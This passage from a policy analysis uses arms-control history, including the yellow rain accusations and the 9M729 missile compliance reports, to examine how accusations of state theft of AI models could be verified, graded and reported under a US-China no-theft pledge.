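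The convention did badly at punishing a violation once it was exposed. Western leaders had good reasons to want Gorbachev to stay in power, and they dealt with the Soviet violation mainly through private complaints. A Chinese government caught stealing an AI model could likewise hope that Washington would put trade first, and it could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Setting a penalty in advance, as Ranger proposed for the INF Treaty, would make exposure more damaging, especially if allies that buy Chinese technology joined in.

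### Protection that does not depend on the pledge

Biological weapons are hard to defend against because the attacker chooses the germ, and a vaccine against anthrax does nothing against plague. Defensive research can also look like weapons research, since scientists may have to grow the germs they are trying to stop. Security at an AI company has neither problem, because limits on how much data can leave a server work against Chinese spies, criminals and dishonest employees, and no foreign government could mistake them for preparations to steal.

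Suppose spies make ten attempts to steal a model, each with a 10 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed. A pledge that stops three attempts reduces that average to 0.7, while security that halves each attempt's chance of success reduces it to 0.5. Doing both reduces it to 0.35. The company's security would still help if China broke the pledge immediately.

Better security would also make a weak pledge safer to sign. Washington could require companies to meet a security standard before the pledge took effect, and keep that requirement however long the two countries went without finding a theft. This would keep D small, because the companies could not relax their security in response to Beijing's promise.

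## Yellow rain and the cost of a wrong accusation

While the Soviet Union was secretly building germ weapons, the United States publicly accused it of a different violation of the same convention, and the accusation was probably wrong. In a speech in West Berlin on September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the Soviet Union and its allies had been using lethal chemicals in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said the United States had physical evidence from Southeast Asia that contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds.

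### The evidence behind the charge

Many of the reports came from the Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos. The CIA had recruited them to fight the communists, who attacked the Hmong after the Americans left in 1975. Refugees in Thai camps described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. By the end of 1981 there were reports of 260 attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths, according to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001). Resistance groups in Cambodia reported another 124 attacks.

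Tests for known chemical weapons found nothing. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of fungal toxins. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported trichothecenes in leaves and stems from Cambodia. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) established from declassified documents that this single unconfirmed analysis was the only physical evidence of toxins when Haig spoke in Berlin. An American doctor had examined patients from the same incidents and blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue.

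Watson and others at the Army's medical intelligence agency thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result without further tests. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to keep the result from the press for a few days to get "the maximum impact".

### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, looked at some yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, all mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to keep the toxins in people's lungs, and Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

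Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on a single leaf, which would be odd if a Soviet factory had made the material in bulk. The grains were also hollow, like pollen that a bee has digested.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, who thought they were bee droppings. Nobody then knew whether Asian honeybees defecated in large enough groups to produce a shower, so in March 1984 the two went to Thailand to investigate with a Thai colleague. Near Chiang Mai they watched bees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. One spot hit Meselson on the forehead, according to *Scientists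 call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, a newspaper report from that April. In 1976, some villagers in eastern China also mistook a shower of bee droppings for poison sprayed from aircraft.

Bee droppings are harmless, so the discovery also cast doubt on the witnesses who had linked them to hundreds of deaths. A team from the Defense and State Departments began reinterviewing refugees in late 1983. One man who had said he saw attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place and had never experienced one. Earlier interviewers had spoken almost entirely to people who said they had witnessed attacks, and had not asked their neighbours.

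The laboratory evidence also proved unreliable. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that the US Army's own chemists tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish government laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of these toxins for years, so traces left on its equipment could have contaminated the samples it tested.

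### What remains disputed

The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and Reagan was still repeating it in 1987. But Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, conceded in 1991 that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan was false. In 1982, UN investigators reported that the allegations were unproven but that the investigators could not disregard circumstantial evidence of some toxic chemical. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), a history from an association of American diplomats, overstates this finding by saying that the United Nations found the accusations false.

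Supporters of the charge argued that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. A Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But the Cambodian leaves reached the Minnesota laboratory about four months after a Thai officer handed them over, so rapid decay would make the original positive result harder to believe.

In the most thorough dissent, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, Katz and Singer examined 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They concluded that somebody did use chemical or toxin weapons, but they could not identify the agent, the purpose or who was responsible. They point out that bees cannot explain the reports from Afghanistan, and that more than 60 percent of the refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. The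 match is weak evidence of poison, because the refugees came from places where armies were fighting and would have seen aircraft whether or not poison was used. Katz and Singer also scored the strength of each kind of evidence themselves, and they acknowledge that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the result.

The two sides disagree about the control samples, taken from people who had not been attacked. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive for trichothecenes and that every control was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 Army report that lists 146 people as controls, 24 of them positive. Since both groups number 146, they may be the same people, mislabelled in one of the accounts. The samples have been destroyed, so nobody can retest them.

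The yellow spots were almost certainly bee droppings. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that this explanation, which Meselson proposed, is now generally accepted. It is harder to rule out that some other chemical was used, but nobody recovered a chemical shell or rocket, and a former CIA officer recalled that hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners knew nothing about such weapons.

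### Why most alarms can be false

Like the detector for distillers described earlier, a fairly good test for theft can be wrong about most of the cases it flags if thefts are rare. Suppose American investigators look at 1,000 suspected thefts of AI technology, of which 50 are real. Their test catches 80 percent of the real thefts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent cases. It will flag 40 real thefts and 95 innocent cases, so only about 30 percent of accusations based on it will be right.

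Catching more of the real thefts would barely help. Even if the test caught all 50, only about a third of its accusations would be correct (50 out of 145). Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of the innocent cases, or about 10 of them, four out of five accusations would be correct.

A second test can have the same effect if it fails for different reasons. Suppose investigators apply another test with the same error rates to the 135 flagged cases and accuse only when both agree. They would make accusations in 32 real thefts and 9 or 10 innocent cases, so about 77 percent of their accusations would be correct. They would also miss 18 of the 50 thefts. In *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature?*, a commentary on investigating chemical and biological attacks, Chevrier makes the general point that nobody can minimise false accusations and missed violations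 at the same time.

The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. If half of the 1,000 cases were real, the same test would flag 400 thefts and 50 innocent cases, so 89 percent of the flagged cases would be thefts. An American official who thinks Chinese companies steal constantly and a neutral diplomat who thinks they rarely do can read the same report and reasonably reach opposite conclusions. Haig's officials already believed that the Soviet Union broke its treaties, which may help explain why one leaf sample seemed sufficient to them.

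### When honest governments get punished

False accusations also weaken deterrence. In the earlier calculation, a thief who keeps a gain G and faces a penalty L with probability p is deterred if pL is at least G. That assumed an honest state was never punished. If an honest state is punished with probability q, honesty has an average value of −qL and theft has an average value of G − pL. Theft does not pay only if

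(p − q)L ≥ G.

The table shows how large the penalty must be if a thief has a 50 percent chance of being punished.

| Chance that an honest state is punished | Penalty needed to deter theft |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times the gain |
| 10% | 2.5 times the gain |
| 25% | 4 times the gain |
| 40% | 10 times the gain |
| 50% | No penalty is large enough |

In the last row, a government is as likely to be punished for behaving well as for stealing, so it might as well steal.

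Repeated suspicion makes this worse. Suppose ten incidents a year make Washington suspect Beijing, and Washington applies the test above to each. If all ten are innocent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If one of the ten is a real theft, the chance of at least one accusation rises only to about 92 percent. The difference between p and q is then 27 percentage points, so to deter the theft, a single round of sanctions would have to harm Beijing about 3.7 times as much as the theft benefited it.

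Accusing states more readily can therefore make theft more attractive. If a lower standard of proof raises the chance of punishing a thief from 50 to 60 percent but raises the chance of punishing an honest state from 5 to 20 percent, stealing adds only 40 points to a state's chance of being punished, down from 45.

### Why two models may look alike

*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to help build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a brief item from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record.

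Outside researchers also doubted the charge. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they cited a lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model.

The dates are a good argument against the claim that K3 got most of its ability from Fable 5. They do not rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, since distillation can work with a few thousand examples. They also have no bearing on Moonshot's alleged use of older Claude models. The US government may have been right that Moonshot copied a model but wrong about which one, much as it was right that the Soviet Union was breaking the biological weapons ban but wrong about the yellow rain.

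Two AI models can resemble each other for innocent reasons. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a company in Beijing can read the same paper as one in San Francisco. Developers train on much of the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI-generated text, so a model may pick up phrases that a rival model uses often even if its developer never queried that model. Engineers change jobs and bring their habits. Companies working on the same problem with similar hardware often find the same solution independently.

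An investigator should therefore check how often the resemblance appears between models made independently, which serve the same purpose as the control samples in the yellow rain case. Suppose 80 percent of copied models share a certain odd mistake with the original, but so do 40 percent of independent models. If the investigator initially put the chance of copying at 5 percent, finding the mistake in the suspected model would raise it only to about 10 percent. If just one independent model in 1,000 made the mistake, the chance would rise to about 98 percent.

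Investigators could estimate these rates by testing models released before the alleged original existed, since those cannot have copied it. A developer could also train its model to give bizarre answers to a few obscure questions and check whether a rival's model gives the same ones. A match would not prove copying, because the rival could have found the answers on a website where a customer had posted them.

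### False clues

An intruder may also try to get someone else blamed. On February 9, 2018, hackers disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Part of their program, later called Olympic Destroyer, contained a record of the software tools used to build it. The record matched one from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record did not fit the rest of the file, and concluded that someone had copied it from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

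A pledge between Washington and Beijing could encourage such tricks. If Russian hackers stole an American model and left Chinese clues, Russia would get the model and might also break up the agreement. China could also steal a model and claim that Russia had framed it. Investigators can reduce both risks by relying on several kinds of evidence that one intruder could not easily fake together, such as network logs, intercepted messages and payments for rented servers.

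### The costs of accusing and of keeping quiet

A wrong accusation can lead to retaliation against an innocent party. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which it accused of making an ingredient of nerve gas for Osama bin Laden's organisation. Tucker writes that the physical evidence the United States disclosed was one soil sample, with no control samples and no confirmation from another laboratory. The United States failed to persuade international opinion, and the factory's owner sued.

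A mistaken accusation of AI theft would more likely lead to trade restrictions, which would also hurt Americans. After the accusation against Moonshot, US officials considered restricting Chinese models under emergency powers and banning them from government systems, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). In response, 179 AI companies asked the government not to restrict Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

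MacCarthy complained that US authorities had "accepted and amplified" the industry's reports of theft. Just Security's commentary criticised Anthropic's proposals for similar reasons, warning that the government would ban Chinese models on the basis of "unproven allegations" while sparing American ones. It recommended that companies take their complaints to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports after hearing a case. Moonshot could then challenge the evidence. Both pieces appeared before the September advisory, which named more companies and gave more detail, but outsiders still could not check most of the underlying data.

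A false charge could also end a no-theft pledge, and China might retaliate by restricting exports that American companies need.

The most lasting harm from a wrong accusation may be lost credibility. Meselson and Robinson warn that a discredited charge makes people less likely to believe later investigations, including those of real attacks. The Reagan administration claimed to have secret intelligence that proved the yellow rain charge but would not release it, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1986 yearbook advised readers to ignore such statements. If the United States loses its allies' trust over a distillation charge, it may struggle to persuade them when a model's weights really are stolen.

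Keeping quiet about a real theft also does harm. The thief can go on using the model, the victim's allies do not know to protect themselves, and other governments may conclude that theft goes unpunished. Douglas Feith, who had served in the Reagan administration, told Tucker that waiting for scientific proof of the yellow rain attacks would have endangered thousands of people. Feith thought the evidence, though perhaps too weak to convict anyone, justified public pressure on the Soviet Union. Reports of lethal attacks fell sharply in 1983, and American officials took this as a sign that the pressure had worked. But reports would also have fallen if interviewers had become harder to convince.

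These costs can be compared. Let W be the cost of accusing an innocent state, S the cost of staying silent about a real theft and P the probability that the theft was real. Accusing is worthwhile if the expected cost of silence, PS, is greater than the expected cost of a mistake, (1 − P)W, which means that

P > W/(W + S).

If a wrong accusation and silence about a real violation would do equal harm, the accuser needs to be more than 50 percent sure. An accusation based on the test that is right 30 percent of the time would make sense only if silence would do about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong accusation.

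The harm from a mistake depends on what the government does, so each response needs its own standard of proof. A company can change its passwords on the slightest suspicion, because nobody is accused. Privately asking Beijing about a theft that never happened, through the new incident channel, might do a tenth as much harm as staying silent about a real one. If so, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of theft was above 9 percent. Tucker suggests that a government should express concern only if a violation is more likely than not, and should ask other countries for sanctions only with something close to the proof needed in a criminal trial.

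Private complaints may achieve nothing. The Carter administration protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and to Moscow again in 1980. All three governments rejected the charges, and the administration then made the charges public. But it could have tested more samples before giving up on private diplomacy, and Haig could have waited for a second laboratory's results.

A government that accuses in public also finds it hard to back down. Robinson and colleagues thought Haig's speech had locked the Reagan administration into its position. The findings of the US government's own team in Thailand came out only through requests for declassified documents. A no-theft pledge could require two laboratories to examine the evidence separately before either government makes a formal charge. It could also require the accuser to publish later findings that weaken its case and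 to lift any sanctions if the charge fails.

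## The 9M729 missile and the annual compliance report

The State Department already publishes an annual report on which governments the United States thinks are breaking their arms control promises. It grew out of Reagan's list of Soviet violations from January 1984. A similar report could track AI theft. Its likely strengths and weaknesses are easiest to see in how successive editions of the arms control report covered one Russian missile, the 9M729.

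### How the State Department grades a violation

*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a history by a State Department official, recounts that the early editions dealt only with the Soviet Union. A 1994 law, in the U.S. Code as *Annual report to Congress*, widened the report to other countries and many more agreements. The Secretary of State prepares it by April 15 each year. The intelligence director must agree to it, and the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give advice. For each suspected violation, the Secretary must assess the damage to American security and recommend a response. A question that appears in one edition must stay in later ones until it is resolved.

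The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, defines the grades. A "violation" is an act that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding agreement. If the facts or the law are uncertain, officials record a "compliance concern". For promises that are only political, the equivalent terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concern". None of these terms has a probability attached, and when officials sometimes add "probably", a reader cannot tell whether they mean 55 percent or 95 percent.

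Much of the evidence and some of the findings go into SECRET and TOP SECRET annexes. In the 2019 edition, the U.S. State Department warned that some findings of violation appeared only in the most highly classified version. A country's absence from the public version therefore does not show that American officials think it is complying.

The law covers arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament, so Congress would probably have to extend it to include a no-theft pledge. If the pledge were a political promise like the 2015 one, the State Department would describe even a proven theft as "non-adherence".

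### Six years from the first test to a public finding

Russia began secretly developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, probably by the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty's ban on such missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, but a country could test a missile beyond that distance from a fixed launcher if it did not intend to base the missile on land. ODNI's 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, says Russia exploited this by flying the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, so American analysts had to establish that both used the same missile.

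The table compares what the public editions disclosed with what had already happened. Most of the details come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* and from Ford.

| Edition | What the public learned | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | No new issues under the treaty | Flight tests began in 2008 |
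| 2014 | Russia had broken the treaty with an unnamed cruise missile | Washington complained to Moscow in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014 |
| 2015 and 2016 | The treaty banned every missile and launcher of this type | Russia finished a full series of flight tests by 2015 |
| 2017 | The kinds of information Washington had given Moscow | Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016 |
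| 2018 | The missile's name and more about the evidence | An American official had named it in November 2017 |

From 2010 to 2013, the State Department wrote each year that "no issues" had been raised. This may have been literally true, because the United States had not yet raised the missile with Russia. But according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American officials had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008 and began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011. Anyone who relied on the public report would have thought Russia was complying.

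The State Department generally attributes such delays to governments hiding what they are doing and analysts needing time to establish the facts. A former official told Congress in 2014, in testimony that Brookings published, that judgments about compliance are often difficult and slow. The administration may also have been reluctant to start a quarrel soon after signing New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The public findings went from no issues to a violation without an intermediate finding of "concern", although that grade is meant for this kind of case.

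The first public finding did not name the missile or cite any evidence, so Russia had little to answer. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Ford, who then worked at the White House, named the missile on November 29, 2017. PONARS Eurasia's *The INF Treaty Culprit Identified. Now What* played down the news, because someone had leaked the name to a researcher in 2015 and the name revealed very little by itself.

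The dispute did become more specific, though. Russia had refused to acknowledge that the missile existed, but now it admitted having the 9M729 and said its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. In the 2018 edition, the State Department wrote that it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that built the missile.

On December 4, 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. According to an American official quoted in Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018), Russia had to get rid of the missile or its launcher, or shorten the missile's range in a way others could verify. Russia offered to display the missile, but the Americans replied that nobody could judge its range by looking at it on the ground. The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019.

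### What the findings changed

By June 2019 NATO's defence ministers were jointly urging Russia to "return to compliance", so they had accepted the American finding. Five years earlier, according to the testimony that Brookings published, no ally seemed to have expressed concern in public. The annual reports were probably only part of the reason for the change, because NATO governments had private briefings and presumably saw better evidence. But a minister explaining the dispute to voters could point to a dated public charge that Washington had repeated every year under two very different presidents.

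In December 2014 Congress cited that year's finding in a law that gave the president 90 days to produce a plan for dealing with the violation and required briefings every six months. The Trump administration responded in December 2017 by announcing economic measures against those who had built the missile and beginning research on an American equivalent.

None of this persuaded Russia to give up the 9M729. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions, and when the United States withdrew from the treaty, the legal limit on building more disappeared. Public findings of a violation had seemed to help with the Krasnoyarsk radar in the 1980s, but Moscow then wanted new treaties that Washington was refusing to conclude.

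Readers could also learn little from the word "violation" about how much the missile mattered. In early 2017 Jim Mattis, about to become defense secretary, told senators that the missile would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By that assessment, the violation fell below Nitze's threshold. Mattis was more worried that tolerating it could weaken other arms control agreements. A report on AI theft should therefore judge separately whether a government broke the pledge and whether the theft was significant.

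### A report that one side writes

The State Department also assesses the United States' own compliance, and in the 2025 edition, as in other years, it found that the country had met all its obligations. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise", complaining that it lacked evidence and hid American failings. Russia had an obvious interest in discrediting the report, but its complaint is easy to believe because the US government always clears itself.

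Some of the report's findings have changed when a new president took office. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) traces the charges about Chinese nuclear testing. In 2019 the Trump administration determined that China had "probably" carried out several nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. In 2020 it added that China had interfered with data from monitoring stations, but the organisation that runs the stations disputed this. Neither charge appeared in the first edition under Joe Biden, and readers could not tell whether analysts had changed their minds or new officials preferred to say less.

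*Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (Landay and Mohammed, 2019) reported that some intelligence and State Department officials thought the 2019 edition slanted the assessment of Iran. Three Democratic committee chairmen objected that it concentrated on Iran and neglected Russia and North Korea, according to *Smith, Schiff, and Engel Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control, Verification* (Office of Rep. Adam Smith, 2019). A fuller version came out in August. *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen, 2019) then reported that officials had removed details of intercepted Iranian attempts to buy equipment for nuclear weapons. The law required the intelligence director's agreement, but that did not prevent the dispute.

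The timing of a disclosure can also look political. The Washington Times (2020) reported that, just before new arms talks, the administration disclosed nine Russian failures to comply.

Outside critics have found the reports too vague or too accusatory. Spring and Dodge's *Annual Compliance Report* (2012), a Heritage Foundation paper, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for blaming other countries while offering little evidence. Both complaints would be weaker if officials explained how sure they were of their findings and why.

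Ford noticed that the reports list more Russian violations when relations with Washington are bad, and concluded that Moscow cheats more then. This is plausible, but American officials may also look harder for violations, or publish doubtful ones more readily, when relations are bad. The reports alone are not enough to separate these explanations. The same problem would arise if the count of Chinese AI thefts rose during a trade war.

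### Who would write a report on AI theft?

The United States could write the report alone. The State Department's reorganised security offices include a Bureau of Emerging Threats (DiNanno, 2026), which could plausibly take on the work. The United States also has the best access to the evidence, since most of the likely victims are American companies. But China would dismiss the report as Russia dismissed the earlier ones, and allies would have to trust conclusions they could not check. If the United States and China wrote the report jointly, each government could block any finding against itself.

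The monitoring of sanctions on North Korea offers two other models. From 2009, a panel of experts reported to the United Nations Security Council on how countries were evading the sanctions. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so its findings were hard to dismiss as American propaganda. In March 2024, after other governments had accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team that October. Its second report, a year later, covered North Korean hacking and remote technology workers. Russia and China cannot veto the new team, but they find it easier to ignore than the panel.

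China could veto a United Nations panel on AI theft, so the allied team is the better starting point. It could be more independent than the team for North Korea if the governments appointed specialists for fixed terms and let them reach their own conclusions. A government could withhold its intelligence sources but could not edit a finding. If a charge rested only on a withheld source, the team would leave it out of the public report, and the government could publish the charge under its own name.

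The specialists would need to examine company logs themselves, because an AI company has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors. They should also investigate the countries that appointed them and accept complaints from Chinese companies. Even if Beijing refuses to take part, it should get each charge in advance and have a few weeks to reply. The panel would print the reply next to the finding.

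### What to count and how sure to be

The panel should count stolen weights, stolen methods and distillation separately, because adding one copied model to 50 suspicious customer accounts would produce a meaningless total. For each case, it should give the dates of the break-in, the copying, the discovery and the company's report to the panel. After a few years, these dates would show whether companies were noticing thefts sooner.

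It also has to publish how many companies took part. If five companies report four thefts in one year and ten companies report six the next, the number of thefts per company falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the second year would look worse to readers who saw only the totals.

The State Department leaves out findings that concern only possible future violations. If the panel adopted this rule, it would ignore a spy who had reached the servers holding a model's weights but had not yet copied them. A warning is most useful at this stage, so the panel should list such intrusions in a separate category.

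To find that a government broke the pledge, the panel has to judge whether a theft took place, who carried it out, and whether a state directed or knowingly supported it. The panel should grade its confidence in each judgment separately. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that there was a theft, 80 percent sure which group did it if there was one, and 60 percent sure that the state was behind it if it has the right group. The chance that all three judgments are right is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46 percent, so the accusation is more likely to be wrong than right.

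The overall probability should therefore determine what the panel publishes. The limits below are one possibility.

| Grade | Chance that the state broke the pledge | What the panel would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Established | At least 95% | The state's name, the evidence and the state's reply |
| Probable | 75% to 95% | The same, with the main reason for doubt |
| Unresolved | 25% to 75% | The incident, without naming a state |
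| Unsupported | Below 25% | The reason for closing the case |

The example above would be unresolved. The public would learn of the theft, and the victim's government could still ask Beijing about it privately.

If a new panel named states only when its confidence was 75 percent or more, some guilty governments would avoid public blame, but the panel could lose most of its credibility over one false charge.

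### Recording doubts and mistakes

If the panel makes 20 findings, assigns each a probability of 80 percent, and those probabilities are accurate, about four findings will be wrong. The panel should have a procedure for publishing corrections from the start.

The American reports have handled some doubtful cases well. In the 1993 edition, officials recorded published claims that Russia had developed a new nerve agent, and added that they lacked the information to judge whether the claims were true. This put the question on record without accusing Russia prematurely. The agent belonged to the family later known as Novichok, which Russia used in an attempted murder in Britain in 2018.

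The annual compliance reports have been worse at acknowledging mistakes. The 1984 edition charged that the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme and had helped to make, transfer and use toxins. The programme was real, but the toxin charge rested on the yellow rain evidence, which was later discredited. Ford quoted both parts of the charge together in 2020. The panel could avoid this by giving every case a permanent number and keeping its full history online. If later evidence weakened a charge, the correction would appear beside the original, and the next edition would open with it. No charge could disappear without explanation, as those about Chinese nuclear testing did.

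A rule that keeps every open question in the report can also be unfair. In the 2025 edition, the State Department still listed a concern about past nuclear work in Burma and referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details. The department said it would help if Burma accepted broader inspections. A country accused of AI theft may have no such option, because it cannot prove that it has no copy of a model. The panel should therefore close an unresolved case after perhaps two years without new evidence, and reopen it if any appears.

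### How often to publish

An annual report would be too slow for AI. If companies discover thefts evenly through the year and the report appears the following April 15, the average wait is six months until the end of the year plus three and a half months of preparation. A theft discovered on January 1 would wait more than 15 months. In general, the average wait is

interval / 2 + preparation time.

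The average of nine and a half months is longer than the usual estimate of the American lead in AI, and actual editions have sometimes taken even longer. The State Department published the 2014 edition in July, and the 2010 edition mainly covered 2004 to 2008.

A quarterly report that took a month to prepare would reduce the average wait to two and a half months. Espionage victims typically take about four months to discover an intruder, so publication would come about six and a half months after the break-in. Monthly reports would save only one more month and leave less time to check the evidence. Even a quarterly report would come too late to stop the thief from using the model, so it could not replace immediate warnings.

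In 2017, Congress tried to speed up reporting on the INF Treaty by requiring the intelligence director to notify it within 15 days of determining that a Russian weapon was inconsistent with the treaty. But the 15 days began only after that determination, which had taken years for the 9M729. For AI theft, the deadline should run from the day a company reports the incident. The panel would then have to include the case in its next quarterly list, even if only as unresolved. Once a year it could review the whole list, revise the grades and judge which thefts had been significant, since a theft's effect may become clear only when the suspected thief releases its next model.
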